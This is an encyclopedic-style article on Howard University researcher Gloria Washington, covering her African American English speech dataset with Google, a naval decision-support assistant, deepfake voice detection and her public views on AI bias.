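In October 2023 Ayesha Rascoe of NPR asked Washington, a biometrics researcher, why people should hand over their voices, which are biometric data. (Rascoe told listeners that Google financially supports NPR.) A recording can identify a speaker even with the name removed, and people can't change their voices as they would a stolen password.

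Washington replied that Google had agreed to guidelines. Google may not seek out the people who provided recordings, and any other company that uses the dataset may not "further marginalize" them. The first rule is clear, although an outsider would have trouble checking that Google follows it. The second is so vague that it's unclear whether a company would break it by, for example, selling speech recognition to a prison that monitors inmates' calls. A license would have to spell out such cases to be of much use.

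She also said she saw the project as a collaboration with Google and expected a consortium of HBCUs to eventually protect the data. The team was still working to establish one when The Hilltop wrote about it. A consortium would spread the work of reviewing requests and make it harder for a company to pressure a single university that depends on its money.

Her longer-term goal was an assistant like Siri or Alexa that can code-switch and speak AAE to users who want it. Such an assistant must produce the dialect convincingly as well as recognize it, and the result could easily turn into caricature. Williams begins her chapter with FN Meka, a digital rapper whose brief record deal in 2022 drew wide criticism for stereotypes of Black people. Washington hoped her own students would build these assistants, which might help avoid caricature.

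### Google's role and Howard's control

Howard owns the dataset and decides who may license it. When it released the data in 2025, it limited access to researchers and institutions at HBCUs and said it would consider others "at a later date", with priority for those whose work fits the project's values. HBCU researchers have to apply with a specific project. Google has a license to use the recordings commercially, including to improve its own products.

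An obvious objection is that Google paid for the project and got the recordings it wanted, which its own products could not supply, before any competitor did. A Black linguist at a university that is not an HBCU has to wait for access, while Google does not. Google also had some influence on the safeguards. Washington told NPR that her side created the guidelines, but Heldreth wrote that Google's AI principles "directly inspired" Howard's best practices.

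Howard's control still matters. In an ordinary arrangement, the company would own the recordings and could reuse or sell them. Howard stores the dataset on campus servers and can refuse access to other companies. Washington told The Hilltop that the university was discussing guidelines with large companies and exploring paid licenses, which could bring in money and add safeguards. Because Howard doesn't make phones, an agreement that excluded Google would have done little for people whose phones misrecognize their speech.

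The protection is weakest against Google, because withdrawing a recording after a model has been trained on it does not remove what the model learned. Howard therefore has much more power over companies that seek the data later than over Google. What it can do about Google depends on the license terms, which neither partner included in its announcement.

Howard, rather than the speakers, owns the dataset. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and found plenty of technical work on fairness but a critical gap in approaches that give communities a say in how developers build and run these systems. Howard goes further than most by putting a Black institution in charge, but newsletters inform participants without giving them a vote. Washington said researchers were also using the dataset to study deepfakes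 and distinguish real voices from fake ones. That could well protect the speakers, but whether it is a fair use of their recordings depends on what they agreed to.

In April 2026, during Howard's Research Month, Washington spoke about a framework for responsible AI. Howard University (2026) reports that her team at its Human-Centered AI Institute created the framework and applied it in Project Elevate Black Voices. The report does not list the framework's principles or describe how it relates to the 2023 guidelines. The framework may be a more general version of the same rules, but outsiders can't use it to judge a license until Howard publishes the text.

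### Access and results by late 2026

As of late 2026, Howard does not appear to have opened the dataset to researchers outside the HBCU network. Washington told The Hilltop that only Google was using it, though she presumably meant that Google was the only company, since HBCUs also have access.

The restrictions make misuse less likely, but they also limit the good the dataset can do. Developers tend to improve what they measure, and Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of 61 evaluations in the technical reports they examined accounted for varied accents. A large collection of natural AAE would make an excellent standard test, but most developers can't run it. Howard could solve this without sharing the recordings by testing companies' models on its own servers and publishing the error rates.

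It is also unclear whether the data has made speech recognition better. Hill wrote in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (October 2026) that the partners were using it to make speech recognition better for Black users. That may be true, but neither Howard nor Google seems to have published a test showing that the data lowered error rates. Google's 2023 work with the classifier used other recordings, so it doesn't show this.

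Google could run the test without much difficulty by training two copies of the same model, one with Howard's recordings and one without, and comparing their word error rates on natural AAE from speakers in neither training set. It should also test both copies on white speakers, because the gap could stay the same even if the software improved for everyone.

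## The Human-Centered AI Institute, public views on AI and current role

Project Elevate Black Voices came out of the Human-Centered AI Institute (HCAI), which Howard established in August 2022 and Washington has directed since that year. According to the institute, its first sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps.

The institute wants AI to be "fundamentally human-aware and community-informed", and its home page lists its focus as society, health and education. According to Washington's speaker page for CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas, the institute aims to create technology that protects people against harm from AI. The Affective Biometrics Lab uses a longer name for the institute, which includes "Socially and Culturally Relevant", and says the institute's goal is for all of humanity to share in the benefits of technology.

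The institute's main project in late 2025 was an assistant for naval officers, which few readers would guess from these statements. The project fits the institute's name if "human-centered" means designing a tool around its users. But an officer's decisions also affect people on other ships, and so far the institute has described only how it designs for the officer.

Four senior research scientists do much of the institute's work, and each leads one of its research centers, according to the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence's *research centers*. Saurav Aryal, Washington's former doctoral student, directs the AI for Positive Change Lab. Howard University's *Saurav K. Aryal, PhD* describes his research as applications of AI in healthcare and the environment and the resulting gaps in performance. Lucretia Williams, who led the speech collection, studies how people use computers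 in health and education. Simone Smarr runs a lab on computing education and is interested in how it can respond to the lives of different communities, according to Howard University's *Simone Smarr, PHD*.

Jaye Nias works on culture and language. In *AI and HU* (2025), Flannery describes Nias's project on adinkra, symbols of the Asante people of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire that stand for proverbs. A user types a question, the program finds a proverb that suits it, and a language model writes advice based on the proverb. The naval assistant works in much the same way, but with military protocols instead of proverbs.

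### The naval decision-support project

The institute calls the assistant TADMUS, for Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress. The Navy had used the same name for a research program that followed the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes, which killed all 290 people on board the plane. Under pressure, members of the crew had misread the ship's data, which showed the plane climbing, and reported that it was descending toward them.

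*Howard's Human-Centered AI Institute Bridges Disciplines to Make AI Work for Humans*, published in The Dig, describes the new project. Christopher Watson, a doctoral student, is adapting a large language model to the task and adding retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers.

Suppose an officer asks what the protocol requires when an unidentified boat keeps approaching and doesn't answer the radio. In the usual version of the technique, a program has already split the documents into passages and turned each one into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It does the same to the question. It then scores each passage by the angle between its vector $p$ and the question's vector $q$:

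$$\text{similarity}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

The program gives the language model the question and the highest-scoring passages, and the model bases its answer on those passages. Howard has not published the details of its own search, which may differ. An augmented-reality display, which overlays information on what the user sees, would then show the advice, using colors and icons to indicate how important each decision is.

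With retrieval, the Navy could replace an outdated protocol without retraining the model, and an officer could check the passage behind the advice. Retrieval should also reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. But the search can return a rule for a similar situation that differs in some crucial way, and the model can then give bad advice that sounds confident.

A comparable tool for pilots had trouble at this step. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) had three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rate answers to five questions from an air combat manual. Average ratings for the three language models ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, and the relevance of the retrieved text most needed improvement. Three pilots are far too few to settle much, and they were not in combat when they read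 the answers.

TADMUS also needs information about the ship's surroundings, but pictures of active naval vessels are scarce and often confidential. Aryal found about 100 images of 30 vessels on YouTube. His lab flipped them and zoomed in to make more. Zooming out was harder, so the lab used generative AI to extend the background and make the ships look farther away. This brought the total to about 1,000 images. Aryal called the results promising but gave no figures.

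The method is sensible, but the 1,000 images still show only 30 vessels, from about 100 original views. A distant ship also looks different from a shrunken photograph of a near one, because haze and waves hide parts of it. Flipping an image can create a ship that doesn't exist, since aircraft carriers normally have their control tower on the right side of the deck and a mirror image puts it on the left.

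Test scores can also be misleading if one version of a photograph is in the training set and another is in the test set, because the model can do well by recognizing the photograph. To avoid this, Aryal's group would have to keep all versions of an image in the same set, and ideally test on real distant ships.

Smarr is working on the display. Her lab was still choosing a device in late 2025 but leaned toward glasses similar to Ray-Ban Meta's. She described the language model as "only half of the problem", since the team also has to decide how to show people what it produces. The Vincennes case is a good reason to take that decision seriously. Smarr asks whether an alert is clear, whether it helps, and when there is too much on the screen.

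### The test with students

Williams ran a pilot test with students in two simulated settings. The calm setting had light background noise, like a coffee shop, and plenty of time to read and decide. The stressful one had loud noise, people yelling commands and a very tight time limit. Students responded to prompts with the help of TADMUS in one of the settings, then filled in a questionnaire on workload and another on stress.

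The workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In its full form, they also go through all fifteen pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If $r_i$ is the rating on a scale and $w_i$ the number of times they picked it, the overall workload is

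$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i.$$

Frustration, which Washington tried to calculate from body signals in her dissertation, is here just something people report.

The stress questionnaire is a perceived stress scale. The standard Perceived Stress Scale covers people's feelings over the past month, so unless Williams adapted it, it would be a poor measure of stress from a few minutes in a noisy room. It could still show how stressed the students were when they arrived.

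A bigger limitation is that, as The Dig describes the test, all the students use TADMUS. Comparing the two settings can therefore show whether noise and time pressure make the work harder, but not whether the assistant helps. To test that, Williams would need other students to do the same tasks in the stressful setting without it, perhaps with the protocols on paper. She would also need to score the decisions, because students can feel calm while making wrong ones. Nias is leading a separate assessment of the model's accuracy.

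The pilot test can still help the team improve the design, and Williams uses it that way, to learn what kind of information reduces stress in each setting. But as of late 2026, the institute does not seem to have published results from the test or any accuracy figures for TADMUS. Its researchers have suggested uses in medical emergencies, evacuations and driving, all of which depend on that evidence.

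### Deepfake voices and tactical autonomy

Washington has a second defense-related role, as a principal investigator at Howard's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA). Tactical autonomy is the ability of machines to carry out short-term military tasks on their own, within limits that people set. The Defense Department announced RITA as the 15th university-affiliated research center in *Howard University Will Be Lead Institution for New Research Center*. These centers maintain expertise the military needs. RITA dates its designation to January 2023.

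Washington studies how to detect deepfake voices there, according to RITA's October 2025 introduction to its interview with her. Deepfake voices are synthetic speech that imitates a real person. In the interview, she spoke more generally about using measurements of the body to recognize people and understand behavior. She told RITA that she valued working with students and on research that would help protect "our systems in the United States". An attacker could threaten such systems by, for example, using a faked voice to give an order in a commander's name.

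Synthetic speech detectors usually cut a recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second, measure the sound in each, and look for traces left by speech synthesis. Keaton, Khanjani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistically Augmented Audio Speech Data (LinguAS)* that most detection models learn only from these frame-level features, not from linguistic information. This information includes cues a linguist might notice, such as a breath in the wrong place.

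Detecting fake voices is a natural subject for Washington, whose speech dataset consists of recordings of real Black speakers. A detector trained mostly on other speakers could flag a real voice as fake because its pronunciation differs from the training data. Nobody at Howard seems to have published a test of this, but the dataset would suit one well.

Such a test would have to measure both the share of real voices that the detector labels fake and the share of fakes that it accepts. Making the detector stricter raises the first share and lowers the second. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both shares at the setting where they are the same. If only one call in a thousand is fake, even a detector with an equal error rate of 2 percent would flag about 20 genuine callers for every fake it caught.

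As of late 2026, Washington appears to have no public paper that gives a detection method and its error rates. RITA's review of 2025 lists publications on brain recordings and drone communications but none on voices. Some defense research stays unpublished, so she may have made progress, but without a paper outsiders can't judge whether she has built a detector or how well it works.

The defense funding has drawn criticism, though not of Washington by name. *Towards an Abolitionist AI* (2021) questions whether Howard trains Black computing scholars "to participate in the reproduction of racist technology". Howard received about $15 million in new computing research awards in 2020. Half came from Defense Department grants in biometrics and cyber defense, while 1 percent went to research on online abuse of Black people.

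Those figures cover a single year, and one $7.5 million award for a center on AI and machine learning is as large as the whole defense share. They also predate both of Washington's defense-related posts. The criticism fits her earlier ear and hair recognition work for government agencies better than it fits a detector of fake voices, which is mainly defensive. Naval decision support falls in between. RITA researcher Armisha Roberts, who also works on decisions under stress, defends that kind of research as a way to bring service members home safely. That is a good reason for the research, but it doesn't address objections to the missions themselves.

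### Public views on AI

Washington's public statements are more about who gets to shape AI than about defense. In January 2024, she gave an interview at CES to WorkingNation, a news organization that covers jobs. According to WorkingNation's *CES 2024*, she thinks legislation and policy can help remedy problems with privacy and bias, including in the workforce. This is the outlet's paraphrase and mentions no particular law, so it is hard to tell how much regulation she would support.

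Washington asked why the discussion could not include community advocates and "the moms and the fathers who are impacted by social media technology and AI". She also wanted to include people of color, women, older people and people who have been incarcerated, because technology affects them in ways that specialists have never thought about.

She made the same case that September on Howard University's podcast, in *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 2* (2024). She said that AI projects need specialists but also "just a regular person to take a step back" and wonder what could go wrong. She described human-centered AI as combining computing with psychology, sociology and other fields, and machine learning with human guidance. The host, Kweli Zukeri, went further and said that the approach puts people above profit.

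Outsiders notice failures that engineers miss, and the discussions at the start of the speech project are an example of how to involve them. It is less clear what should happen when they object. A parent who can describe a harm but cannot delay a product may change nothing. Washington did not say in either interview whether she wants such people to vote on decisions or only to be heard.

Washington asks her students to consider how each semester project could "further marginalize someone" and how they could address it, even if only with a written statement. A statement alone won't protect anyone, but the question is useful if students ask it early enough to change the design.

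Washington said on the National Geographic podcast in 2021 that a computer cannot be biased. She spoke more directly about the causes of bias in 2024, saying in Howard University's *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 1* that when data is homogeneous, "the AI actually is biased". She gave the example of a program that has seen only short, light-skinned Black children and so fails to recognize a tall, dark-skinned 13-year-old.

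She added that developers also test these systems on the same homogeneous data, which helps to explain how they miss the problem. Suppose a program makes errors on 2 percent of light-skinned children and 40 percent of dark-skinned ones. If 95 percent of the children in the test are light-skinned, the overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%.$$

A developer who looks only at the average would think that the program works well.

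Her explanation is convincing for recognition, where more varied examples help a program find the correct answer, but less complete for decisions about people. In the second episode, her frequent co-author Legand Burge said that algorithms can produce biased results even with diverse data, and that historical records can contain biased human decisions. For instance, if doctors have undertreated Black patients' pain, a model that learns to copy them will do the same, however many Black patients are in the records.

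Bias in language models could also limit the benefits of better speech recognition. Flannery cites a 2024 study in *Nature*, which found that language models showed covert negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English. A phone could transcribe a job applicant's words perfectly and pass them to a model that rates the applicant lower for the dialect. This problem is separate from the one Washington's dataset addresses, and the models in that study are now old.

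Other guests on the podcast emphasized different points. Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, agreed that skewed data matters but also blamed technology workers' ignorance of society. Washington seems to accept much of this, since she asked how she could "even think of AI" without knowing sociology or psychology. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that training models on human feedback had reduced bias far more than he expected. Zukeri compared that to putting band-aids on an underlying problem. None of them was replying to Washington, and no published criticism seems to address her views directly.

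Washington also said that voice assistants in cars, including her own BMW, don't understand Black drivers, which could lead to a crash. Repeating a command could plausibly distract a driver, but she gave no accident figures. She said her team was running samples of its recordings through voice assistants to show companies "how bad your systems are". She expected the project's lessons to help speakers of African dialects and people who learned English later in life.

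Her Howard faculty profile attributes two further views to her from these episodes: that AI is a boon to creativity and productivity, and that deepfakes are a growing concern. In the transcripts, Zukeri and other guests make the remarks on deepfakes and AI's creative potential. The profile seems to present a description of the podcast as her opinions.

In the RITA interview, Washington told students that the arts matter in science and engineering and that "you can be creative and use AI at the same time". She advised them to find a passion outside AI and bring it into their work, perhaps as the basis for a business. In the podcast, she encouraged students to think of themselves as producers of technology as well as consumers.

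Some people at Howard are less comfortable with the combination. Olivia Ocran, an English major, told Flannery that AI has no place in writing because it steals other people's work. David Green, who worked on the speech project, worries that it "flattens language" by drawing on a limited set of writers. Washington's advice is mostly about what students could build and doesn't answer either objection, both of which are about writing.

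### Recognition and current posts

In 2025 *EBONY* magazine named Washington to its Power 100 list as a STEM Trailblazer. RITA's *Howard University's Dr. Gloria Washington Named to EBONY Magazine's 2025 Power 100* quotes her as calling it her proudest achievement, "because I didn't think my work was recognized". The honor reflects her public standing, particularly among Black Americans, but is little evidence of the technical quality of any one project.

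Washington was still an associate professor in Howard's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science in August 2026, according to her faculty profile. The profile also lists the Human-Centered AI Institute and the Affective Biometrics Lab, which she still runs. Howard University reported on her work with the institute's team in April 2026. The latest dated confirmation of her role at RITA is from October 2025, and there is no sign that she has left. She teaches affective computing, human-computer interaction, user experience design and applied data science. Her funders include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, the Navy and the National Science Foundation.

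Her profile biography exists in two versions. In the earlier one, she asks how technology can encourage positive emotions "while reducing systematic racism and barriers to equity", and seeks to give voices to "the underserved and marginalized". The later one, which mentions the *EBONY* award, instead has "while reducing barriers to entering technology" and "everyone that felt silenced". In both, she hopes that technology can require people to feel empathy and "not just look away".
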